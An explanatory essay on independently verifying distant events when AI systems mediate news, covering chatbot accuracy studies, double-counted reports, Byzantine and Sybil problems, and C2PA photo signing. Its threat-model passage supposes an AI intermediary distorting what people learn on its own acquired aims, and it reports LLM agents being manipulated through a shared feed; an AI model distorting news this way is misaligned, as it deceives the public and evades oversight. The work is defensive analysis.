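# How societies could independently verify distant facts if AI mediated their information

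## How news of distant events reaches people, and where it can be altered

Independent verification of a distant event means finding out whether it happened without trusting whoever delivers the news. People rely on such news for almost everything that happens beyond their own street. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain that no one has the time or means to master every subject, so everyone relies on the testimony of scientists, journalists and others who were in a position to look.

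Until recently, news of distant events reached people mostly through reporters, editors and officials. AI systems now do some of their work. An AI intermediary is an AI system that selects, summarises or translates the information a person receives, or answers questions about it. Chatbots and the software that ranks social media feeds are both examples. If most people learned about the rest of the world through a handful of these systems, a society would need another way to find out whether what the systems reported was true. A verification channel is a route by which evidence of a distant event can reach people in a form that can be checked, such as a signed photograph, a seismometer, a satellite image or a second count of the votes. Every channel has control points, which are the people, companies, states, keys or machines whose capture is enough to block or falsify it.

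### From an explosion to a belief

Suppose an ammunition depot blows up outside a provincial town, two thousand kilometres from the reader. People in the town see the flash, and a seismometer in the next valley registers the shock. Someone films the smoke on a phone and sends the video over the mobile network to a messaging channel, where an editor at a news agency finds it. The agency runs a story and forty outlets rewrite it, though all these reports may still descend from one original observation, called the evidence root. An AI assistant condenses several of the reports into three sentences. The reader then believes that a depot exploded and that eleven people died.

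The chain therefore runs from event to observation, record, transmission, publication, AI summary and belief. Someone can interfere at every link before the last:

| Link | Invention | Alteration | Withholding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A staged blast | Planted or missing wreckage | A cordon around the site | Access only after the clean-up |
| Observation | A paid witness | A coached or mistaken memory | A witness too frightened to talk | Testimony only after emigration |
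| Record | An AI-generated video | A real video with a false date | A confiscated phone | A log that stays secret for months |
| Transmission | A message from a stolen account | A substitute file | A network shutdown | A throttled connection |
| Publication | A story about a blast that never happened | The right blast, the wrong culprit | A dropped story | A story held until after an election |
| AI summary | A made-up detail or source | A swapped figure, a lost "reportedly" | No mention of the blast | An answer from last year's training data |

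Interference generally gets easier closer to the reader. Staging a blast takes explosives and a site, and a real one is hard to hide because thousands of people may have heard it. Changing an assistant's instructions or search results takes a few keystrokes and affects every reader at once. But if the depot is in a closed military zone with a single camera, the camera is the weak point, and tampering with it affects every later stage.

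Withholding and delay are also harder to catch than forgery, because they leave no object, such as a fake video, to check for flaws. A reader who has never heard of the depot has no reason to ask about it.

The last link is people's beliefs, which, unlike the earlier links, nobody can edit directly. But an interested party can give people a reason to discard a true belief.

### Checking a file and checking a fact

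Checking whether a photograph is genuine means establishing whether a camera took it, when and where, and whether anyone has changed it since. The result doesn't settle what happened, such as whether a depot exploded and who was responsible. The capture of Nicolás Maduro shows why these questions should be kept separate.

On 3 January 2026 President Trump announced that US forces had captured Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Photographs of him under armed guard at an airfield went viral. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that a watermark detector identified some of them as made with Google's AI tools. Tuquero (2026), in *After Nicolás Maduro’s capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral*, traced another to a user of the social network X, who said he had made it with AI. It showed soldiers in fatigues leading Maduro away, but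 the escorts in authentic pictures wore no fatigues. The capture was real even though these images were fake, so showing that an image is fake does not prove that the event it depicts never happened.

Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, describes how Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery in June 2026. A photograph of the damage could pass every technical test without showing who fired the shell.

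A little probability makes the point exact. The weight of a photograph as evidence for a claim is the ratio

P(photograph exists, if the claim is true) / P(photograph exists, if the claim is false).

If smoke over a depot looks the same after an accident as after a missile strike, the likelihood ratio for "a missile hit it" is about one, and even an authentic picture of the smoke barely changes the odds. Similarly, if forgers would have made the fake Maduro pictures because of a rumour alone, neither the pictures nor the discovery that they are fake is good evidence about whether he was captured. Checking a file helps to estimate how likely the picture would be if the claim were true and if it were false, but the estimate also requires other knowledge, such as what else could have caused the smoke, who was in range and what the instruments registered. Many claims, such as that nobody warned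 the town, have no single file to check.

Easily made fakes also make real evidence easier to deny. In a 2019 law review article on deepfakes, the American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend, meaning the benefit a guilty party gets from calling genuine evidence fake when people know that fakes are easy to make. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the mechanism as a greater reward for denial and delay, even where the allegation is true. Suppose nine in ten clips of explosions are generated, and viewers cannot tell them from real ones. A sensible viewer then gives every clip, including the real one, a one-in-ten chance of being real. The owners of a depot that did explode can cast doubt on the real clip by pointing to the other nine, without forging anything themselves.

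### How much news passes through AI systems, and how accurately

The broadest figures on chatbot use for news come from the Digital News Report, a yearly survey by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, which in 2026 covered 97,520 people in 48 markets. In the institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 10% of respondents used a standalone chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Britain had the lowest share of any market, at 4%. South Korea's share doubled within the year to 14%, while the United States, Britain, France and Germany saw no growth. Only 1% of respondents called chatbots their main source of news, according to the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest.

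These numbers leave out social media feeds and the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. More respondents now get news from social media and video networks (54%) than from news organisations' own sites and apps (51%), and ranking software determines much of what appears on those networks. Under the wide definition of an AI intermediary, the share of respondents who get news through one is probably already above half, though for most of these people the software only selects news and does not rewrite it.

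About 42% of chatbot users said they always or often click through to the original source, and they were more likely to do so to verify the story than people who click through from search or social media. People may overstate such habits in a survey. A third of users ask the chatbot itself how reliable a source is, so that check relies on the same system that needs checking.

The largest study by journalists of AI assistants' accuracy is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of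 answers, often because the cited page did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini did far worse, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants.

The 45% figure counts missing links and thin context as well as falsehoods. The prompts also steered the assistants towards each broadcaster's own material, and the graders worked for organisations with a stake in the result. In the BBC's own comparison, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of testing. But leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake had significant issues, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The death toll from a distant disaster can change by the hour, and few readers can check it.

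Later tests on newer models show much better results but a similar weakness. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. The questions were drawn from same-day BBC reports in six languages. Four of the six chatbots scored above 90%, and the best reached 95.6%. In a one-day check without answer options, scores fell by 16 to 17 points on average. Accuracy was 79% on Hindi questions, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages.

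In over 70% of the errors, the chatbots had failed to find a relevant page or had found the wrong one. When they found the right page, they nearly always extracted the right answer. For example, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant mariners at 7%, but the chatbots answered from English-language sources, which gave 10% to 12%. Whoever controls what the search index returns therefore largely determines the answer, without changing the model.

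*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) examined open-ended answers to 3,135 prompts on politics and current affairs. The answers came from four leading models of May 2026 with web search available. An AI judge checked every verifiable claim and rated 0.85% to 4.3% of them false, depending on the model. Because an average answer contained 11 to 19 verifiable claims, 8.9% of the best model's answers and 42.9% of the worst model's contained at least one rated false. The judge tended to err by rating true claims false, and human experts agreed with one another only moderately, so the real rates may be somewhat lower.

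Chatbots can also handle false news stories better than the search engines they replace. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. When asked "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", every chatbot caught the false premise.

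### Why ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro

In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the writer Gary Marcus recounts that on the morning of the Venezuelan raid, journalists at Wired asked the free versions of several AI products why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. ChatGPT's answer included the words "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's Gemini did not.

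The training cutoff is part of the explanation. A language model learns from text that its developer gathered up to some date, and its stored knowledge doesn't change afterwards. The cutoff for the version of ChatGPT in question was 30 September 2024, according to Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. In text from before that date, Maduro is president and no invasion has taken place. The model has no record of the fifteen months since, and no internal signal that distinguishes events that didn't happen from events that happened after its data ends. It therefore tends to treat a question that assumes an invasion as having a false premise, and to correct it.

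A model needs a live search to learn about events that happened after its training data ends. Claude's training data also ended before the raid, but it answered correctly because it searched the web. Suzgun and colleagues measured this dependence by turning search off. Accuracy on their US and Canadian questions fell to between 51% and 61%, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

The cutoff only partly explains the outdated answers. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* points out that a cutoff alone would make answers consistently out of date, but researchers at Columbia's Tow Center got varying answers to the same question. ChatGPT could search the web but sometimes did not. Perplexity failed for a different reason. A spokesperson told Wired that its software had classified the query as "likely fraud" and passed it to a weaker model.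 Users could not see this routing decision, which let outdated information from training into the answer.

The Maduro question and the monastery question both ask why a startling thing happened. Rejecting the premise was right for one and wrong for the other, but the wording gives no sign of which is which. Search alone does not solve this problem. When Suzgun and colleagues inserted subtle falsehoods into questions about real news, four models' scores fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, even with search still on.

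### Four levels of adversary

All these figures concern unintentional errors. A low error rate doesn't protect against a deliberate lie about one event, and may even help the liar, because people stop checking a source that is nearly always right. How well a verification channel resists deliberate interference depends on what the adversary can access. We can distinguish four levels of access, each of which includes the powers of the one before.

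A forger can fabricate any file or account of events but controls none of the channels that carry them. The X user with the fake Maduro photograph had only this power, whatever his intentions, because he had just an image generator and an ordinary X account.

A gatekeeper also controls most publishers, platforms and AI intermediaries. Meta showed part of this power in August 2023, when it removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada during a dispute over payments to publishers. A full gatekeeper could remove a single story from nearly every outlet and AI assistant and replace it with another.

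A coercer can also order or pressure companies and institutions within its reach. In March 2022 Russia introduced prison terms of up to fifteen years for "false information" about its armed forces, and several independent Russian outlets stopped covering the war in Ukraine or closed. Newsrooms abroad were beyond Russia's reach and kept covering the war.

An infiltrator can also alter instruments, devices and signing keys, which are the secret numbers that a device or institution uses to certify a file. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while it played recordings of normal readings on the operators' own instruments.

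An adversary at any level may be a state, a company or an AI system. An AI system that answers most people's questions about the news is already in a position to distort what they learn, whether on its owner's orders or because of aims it acquired in training. But it can't control the evidence in the town that heard the blast unless it can also reach the phones, the seismometer and the people there.

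## Why many agreeing reports may amount to one piece of evidence

A reader who sees forty outlets report the depot explosion, rather than one, may feel surer that it happened. How much surer they should be depends on whether the outlets found out separately. Two reports are independent if, given what actually happened, an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. Forty rewrites of one agency story are far from independent, because a mistake by the agency's editor will probably appear in all forty.

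### What a second report adds

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 4 to 1 in favour mean a probability of 4/5, or 80%. The rule is

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio has the same meaning for a report as for a photograph.

A source that is right 80% of the time reports an explosion with probability 0.8 if there was one and 0.2 if there wasn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A reader who starts at even odds moves to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second independent report of the same quality multiplies the odds by 4 again, and a third brings them to 64 to 1, or about 98.5%.

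If ten outlets repeat a single source, the first report again takes the reader to 4 to 1, or 80%. The other nine would match the first whether or not the depot exploded, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader should stay at 80%. Someone who mistook the ten for independent reports would multiply by 4 ten times and end up at more than a million to one.

Whether reports are independent or copied matters most for startling claims. If the odds start at 100 to 1 against a claim, one report brings them to 25 to 1 against, and forty copies of that report don't change them further. Four independent reports bring them to about 2.6 to 1 in favour.

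### How people and AI models count copies

Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a duplicate detector over 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and so left out many near-copies. In a labelled sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 carried the same news-agency story and 40 came from outlets with the same owner. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages, but removing it hardly changed the overall share.

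Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people allow for this kind of overlap. Their participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers each produced an unbiased signal. One group saw the signals directly, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0. The other group saw the first computer's 12 and reports from three intermediaries, which each averaged the 12 with one of the other signals to give 10.5, 11 and 6. The first computer was like a news agency that three newspapers rely on.

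Both groups had the same information, because the second group could use the 12 to recover the original signals from the averages. The best estimate for both was 7.75, the mean of the four signals, but averaging the second group's four numbers at face value gives 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

The second group leaned significantly towards the shared source in nine of the ten tasks, although everyone had first passed a quiz on how the reports were produced. Tripling the payment made people spend longer but did not reduce the error. Most participants either corrected for the overlap almost fully or ignored it. In a version with only two computers and one intermediary, the typical error disappeared, and most people who saw both arrangements in turn also answered correctly. The hard part therefore seems to be noticing the overlap, and newspaper readers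 have no diagram to show them which reports were copied from others.

Double counting made the estimates vary too much with the shared source, but because the shared signal was unbiased, it did not push them in any one direction on average. An adversary who controls the shared source can push them in a chosen direction.

Language models can make a similar mistake. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, so the models had little besides the reports to judge by. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of the false claims when it saw one report and 71% when it saw three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a somewhat larger model, the figures were 21% and 90%.

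Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went only from 64% to 76%, a rise that chance could explain. But it accepted every false claim when the three reports differed in wording, and an AI system can reword a report in seconds. When identical reports came with a note that they were reprints of one wire story, the model accepted none of the claims, true or false. It had accepted most of them on a single report without a note, so the note evidently worked as a general warning and did not lead the model to treat the reports as one source. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

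### Reports that share part of their evidence

Many reports are neither pure copies nor fully independent. Suppose several analysts estimate the size of the explosion from the same video. If they all assume the wrong distance between the camera and the depot, their estimates will all be wrong in the same direction. Each analyst also makes measurement errors of their own. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, works out how much such reports are worth together:

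1. Each estimate equals the true size plus a shared error from the video, with variance σ², plus a private error by the analyst, with variance ν². The total error variance of one estimate is v = σ² + ν².
2. The correlation between the errors of any two estimates is the shared fraction of that variance, ρ = σ² / (σ² + ν²).
3. Averaging m estimates shrinks the private part to ν²/m and leaves the shared part as it was. The error variance of the average is therefore σ² + ν²/m, which equals v[1 + ρ(m − 1)] / m.
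4. The average of n fully independent estimates would have error variance v/n. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of reports:

n = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

With ρ = 0.5, ten reports are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. As m grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 here, so adding more such reports can never raise it above two.

| Correlation ρ | 3 reports | 10 reports | 100 reports | Ceiling |
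|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Survey statisticians apply the same correction to samples of people who resemble one another. The correction is exact only for numerical reports whose errors are normally distributed and equally correlated between every pair. It is a rough guide for yes-or-no reports.

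The analysts' private errors may be correlated too, especially if the analysts are copies of one AI model that misreads the video in the same way each time. If the correlation between these errors is γ, averaging removes only the part that differs between analysts, and the error variance can never fall below σ² + γν². The correlation between whole reports rises to (σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²), which lowers the ceiling. Running more copies of the model doesn't raise the ceiling, and neither does varying the prompt if the same errors persist.

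### Why the reports themselves cannot settle the count

Bara proves that no software can read a set of reports and always work out how many evidence roots they have, so such software would be at best a partial remedy.

Two outlets report that the depot exploded. Each is right with probability p, and the prior odds of an explosion are even. If the second outlet copied the first, the correct probability that the depot exploded is p. If the two investigated separately, it is p² / [p² + (1 − p)²]. For p = 0.8, these are 80% and 94%. The text of the reports can be identical in both cases, so a rule based only on the text must give the same answer in both. In at least one case, that answer will be wrong by at least half the gap between the correct values, or about 7 percentage points here. Choosing the answer at random does not lower this minimum error on average.

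The proof still allows good guesses. Metales and colleagues found that text matching caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites that three AI models produced. They then measured what share of the names, dates, figures and quotations in each later article was missing from the earlier one. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had separately reworked the same wire story, interview or press release, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. The reports in the remaining pairs would count as separate sources.

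Bara also measured the harm from miscounting, in more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies, whose revenues it could not know from its training. It estimated each company's revenue from three figures, two of which required a calculation. Each memo was somewhat off from the true revenue, as a real document might be.

The estimates for each company were then combined into a single 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Coverage is the proportion of intervals that do contain it. For a method that treats all reports as independent, coverage fell from 0.940 with one report to 0.263 with 32 reports from the same memo. The combined estimate had improved only slightly, but the interval had narrowed as though the reports came from 32 separate memos. A method that accounted for the shared memo kept its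 coverage between 0.850 and 0.940.

In a second experiment, Bara fixed the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 for the method that assumed the reports were independent and 0.860 for the method that used their true roots. The gap closed as the number of memos rose, and with 16 memos, one per report, both methods reached 0.927. Having many reports therefore did no harm when each had its own root.

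Knowing the roots was not quite enough to reach 0.95 coverage, because the model tended to misread the same memo in the same way. Bara estimated γ, which measures this tendency, at 0.719. If the misreadings were unrelated, 32 readings of one memo would be worth about 2.9 independent reports, but with this γ they are worth about 1.2. Correcting for the shared misreadings brought coverage to between 0.940 and 0.953. Bara decided to test this correction after seeing the simpler method fail, but estimated γ from separate data.

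A final experiment tested software that groups reports by how similar their explanations are and counts each group once. Bara replaced the explanations with text in different fixed styles without changing the estimates. Switching from similar to dissimilar wording raised the average number of groups by 1.425, while increasing the number of memos from one to four changed it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. The software merged reports from different memos at some similarity thresholds and split reports from the same memo at others. Even at the best threshold, the higher of these two error rates was 0.846.

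These wordings were deliberately artificial, and all the experiments used one small model and one kind of memo. The effects in real news could be larger or smaller. The impossibility proof does not depend on the experiments.

### What a record of sources can and cannot establish

If the text of the reports can't show whether they share a source, each report could carry a record of where its information came from. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes an AI system that does this. The system borrows from the study of hadith, the reported sayings and deeds of the Prophet Muhammad, which scholars grade by the chain of people who passed them on. It counts a second chain as corroboration only if the two chains have separate narrators, AI model families and upstream sources. In all eight control cases designed to catch false corroboration, the system correctly did not count the second chain.

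Such records have limits, several of which Bara sets out. Two reports with no recorded source in common may still share an unrecorded one, and the same interference can affect two sensors. A language model asked only to paraphrase a report may add something from its training data, which then becomes another unrecorded source. Even a perfect record shows only where a claim came from, and the original observation may be wrong.

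People may also lie about their sources. If a system gives more weight to independent evidence, anyone pushing a claim gains by hiding a common original source or inventing several separate ones. Honest people may also have to conceal their sources, such as a journalist who must protect two informants. Bara suggests cryptographic proofs that would show two reports share no original source without revealing what the sources are, but leaves their design to future work.

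### Why more judges cannot repair bad evidence

The eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem is a classic reason for trusting large groups. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors all see the same evidence. In their model, each juror is more likely than not to interpret that evidence as an ideal observer would, so a large enough jury will almost certainly reach the ideal observer's verdict. But the ideal observer can be wrong, for instance if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair onto the crime scene. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority therefore approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If the evidence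 misleads in one case in ten, a million jurors will be right about nine times in ten.

The same problem can arise among AI systems. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports an experiment with agents that read a shared feed. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when they decided by majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

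There is an exception to the rule that separate sources are better. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compare two positive readings from one instrument with one positive reading from each of two instruments. An instrument is reliable with probability r. If it is unreliable, it gives random answers that are positive with probability a. They prove that two instruments are better only if

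1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0.

If r = 0.3 and a = 0.1, two positive readings from the same instrument have a likelihood ratio of about 44, compared with 28 for one from each of two instruments. An instrument that answers at random would rarely give two positives in a row, so the second positive is good evidence that the instrument works.

The exception is little help to news readers because it requires a fresh measurement each time, and a reprint does not provide one. It also assumes that unreliable sources err at random. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) shows that separate sources regain their advantage if unreliable ones are systematically biased. For example, a propaganda outlet that always blames the enemy will give the same answer every time it is asked. With the same r, two such answers from one outlet of unknown reliability have a likelihood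 ratio of 1.4, while answers from two independent outlets have a ratio of 2.0. *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* (Osimani and Landes) finds that exceptions can return if a biased source still responds partly to the truth. The value of repeated reports from one source therefore depends on how that source is likely to fail.

### When one cause captures every channel

The same reasoning applies to the channels through which a society checks events. Suppose it has k channels, and an adversary can capture each of them separately with probability q. There is also a common cause of failure, meaning one fault, owner or order that makes several seemingly separate channels fail together. Let c be the probability that such a cause delivers all k channels at once. If it does not, with probability 1 − c, the adversary has to capture them one by one, and succeeds with all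 of them with probability q^k. The total probability of complete capture is

c + (1 − c)q^k.

Let q = 0.2 and k = 5. Without a common cause, the adversary captures all five channels with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about one in 3,000. With c = 0.1, the probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032 = 0.1003, about 300 times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause.

| Number of channels | Complete capture, c = 0 | Complete capture, c = 0.1 |
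|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.00% |

After the third channel, adding more of the same kind barely reduces the risk, but halving c to 0.05 cuts the risk for five channels from 10% to 5%. Finding even a poor channel that the common cause can't reach therefore helps more than adding several good ones that it can reach.

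These values of q and c are illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones. But some common causes are easy to see. Russia's 2022 law on "false information" threatened every newsroom in the country at once, and one government may be able to make several satellite operators withhold the same images. Others are harder to spot, such as a single AI model used by five fact-checking services.

An adversary needs to capture only three of the five channels to deceive a reader who goes with the majority. With the same figures, the probability of capturing at least three is about 15%.

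### Agreement between parties who may be lying

Computer scientists have studied how honest participants can agree when some others lie. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagine generals camped around an enemy city who communicate by messenger. Some are traitors, and the loyal ones must all follow the same plan.

With three generals, a single traitor can make this impossible. Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants, who then compare them. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack", but Lieutenant 2 says he received "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who did receive "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite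 things.

Lamport and colleagues show that, with unsigned messages, the problem can be solved only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. With four generals and one traitor, for example, each lieutenant can pass on the order to the other two and follow the majority of the three versions he receives.

Digital signatures, which others can check but not forge, remove this limit. A commander who signs two different orders leaves proof of the deception. Once the loyal lieutenants have exchanged the orders they received, they all hold the same signed set and can apply the same rule to it. They can then agree however many traitors there are, as long as their messages get through. A gatekeeper could block those messages, and an infiltrator could steal the signing keys.

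The generals may still agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty radar can supply meaningless values, and their method guarantees only that every computer uses the same value. Similarly, a hundred archives could use this method to ensure they all hold the same ministry statement about the depot. The ministry could still lie to all of them, though it could no longer give them different versions unnoticed.

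The two-thirds rule also assumes that each participant is a separate party. On an open network, one party can pose as hundreds. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this tactic and showed how hard it is to prevent. Unless a trusted authority certifies identities, participants must test strangers themselves or rely on others to vouch for them.

A test could require all newcomers to solve a computational puzzle at the same time, so that one computer can't solve them all. But a party with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as a hundred participants. If the tests take place at different times, a single party can pass them one after another and create as many identities as it likes. Vouching fails for a similar reason. If q members must vouch for each newcomer, q dishonest members can admit any number of invented newcomers.

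Douceur concludes that large open networks need an authority to certify identities. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, such an authority in practice has to check manually or in person that each participant is distinct, which can be slow and expensive. Someone could also coerce the authority into certifying a thousand people who don't exist. These difficulties arise when participants are strangers known only by their messages. Inspectors can confirm that two seismic stations are distinct by visiting both.

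Even distinct participants may not have separate evidence. A thousand real people can repeat the same broadcast, and two real news outlets can agree on a lie. Metales and colleagues simulated pairs of outlets that coordinated on a false claim without copying each other's text. A rule that accepted any claim with two apparently separate chains of reports accepted all of these false claims.

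## How the C2PA standard signs photographs and videos

A record of where each report came from would help readers see how many original observations the news is based on. For photographs, video and audio, the main attempt to create such a record is a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The standard attaches a signed record, called a Content Credential, to a file. This record describes the file's provenance, meaning its origin and editing history.

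### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters, from a file of any size. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check that they have the same video by comparing the 64 characters over the phone.

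A digital signature ties a hash to a key. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. If m is the file and H is the hash function, the signer calculates

s = Sign(private key, H(m)).

Anyone can then run Verify(public key, H(m), s). The result is "valid" only if someone signed that hash with the matching private key.

A public key is a number, so readers also need to know whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that links a public key to a named company, person or device. It has an expiry date, and the authority can revoke it earlier, for instance after a thief copies the private key. The reader's software holds a list of the authorities it accepts, called a trust list. Web browsers use the same arrangement to check that a bank's website belongs to the bank.

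### From the shutter to the reader's screen

Suppose someone photographs the smoke over the depot with a camera that supports the standard. C2PA (2025) describes the parts of the record in *C2PA Content Credentials Explained*, and they fit together like this:

1. The sensor captures the scene and the camera turns it into an image file. The camera also holds a private key, ideally inside a chip that can use the key but never releases it.
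2. The camera writes a set of statements about the file, called assertions. The standard defines 20 kinds and allows others. Every record must contain a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited".
3. Every record must also contain a hard binding, which is usually a hash of the image data. If anyone later changes a protected pixel, the hash no longer matches. The standard has five kinds of hard binding, because a long video or a device with little memory needs a different method from a small photograph.
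4. The camera gathers the assertions into a structure called the claim and signs it. One of those assertions contains the image's hash, so the signature covers both the statements and the picture.
5. The assertions, the claim and the signature make up the manifest, which the camera normally embeds in the file. An outside authority can add a timestamp to show that the manifest existed by a certain time.
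6. A news agency crops the picture. The old hash doesn't match the cropped version, so the editing software creates a new manifest with its own hash and signature, and lists the original photograph as an "ingredient". Repeated edits form a chain that leads back to the camera.
7. The reader's software, called a validator, recalculates the hash, checks the signature and follows the certificate to an authority on the trust list.

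A screenshot breaks this chain because it creates a new file without the manifest. If someone has stored a copy of the manifest in a database, software may be able to find it from the picture alone, for example by reading an invisible watermark. The watermark consists of tiny changes to the pixels that encode an identification number, which a decoder can often read even after compression or cropping. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a manifest can describe an edit precisely but is easily lost, whereas a watermark holds less information but may survive long enough to lead back to the manifest.

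A fingerprint can also be used to find the manifest, without altering the picture. It is a "soft" hash, calculated from a simplified version of the image so that similar pictures give similar values, and software searches a database for a near match. Because different pictures can also match, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), recommends that a person review each match. Whichever method finds the manifest, the manifest's hard binding belongs to the original file and won't match a compressed copy, so someone still has to compare the two pictures.

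### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential proves that someone with access to a particular private key signed these bytes together with these statements, and that the protected parts have not changed since. It also shows that an authority on the trust list linked the key to a name. C2PA stresses that a credential involves no judgement about whether the recorded history is true.

A camera signs whatever light reaches its sensor, so a signed photograph may show a scene that isn't real. Someone could display an AI-generated explosion on a good screen, photograph the screen and obtain a valid credential. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a 3D check that can tell a solid subject from a flat screen, although as of December 2026 the service covers only still images. A staged explosion with actors as casualties has real depth and would pass such a check.

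The caption may also be false. A real photograph of last year's accident can circulate with the caption "missile strike this morning". If the caption is part of the signed record, the signature shows only who vouched for it. A credential can make a photograph much stronger evidence that a camera photographed smoke, but not that a missile caused the smoke.

Apple has built a system separate from C2PA, called Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro, which it announced in September 2026. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) describes how it works. The sensor generates its own key in the factory and signs the raw data before any other part of the phone can alter it. The signed data stays on the phone as a "digital negative" until the owner chooses to send it to Apple's servers. The servers check the signature, process the data into a viewable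 picture and sign the result.

Apple also looks for raw data that its sensors should not physically produce, and can revoke every image from a suspicious sensor. Gregory considers this the most reliable way yet to show what a camera captured, but notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its checks detect photographs of screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same problem.

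### How a Nikon camera signed a picture it never took

On 27 August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera. Within days a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a flaw in the mode that combines several exposures into one picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) recounts that he first got his camera to sign an image from a second camera that had no certificate, and then an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signature was valid because the camera made it with its real key.

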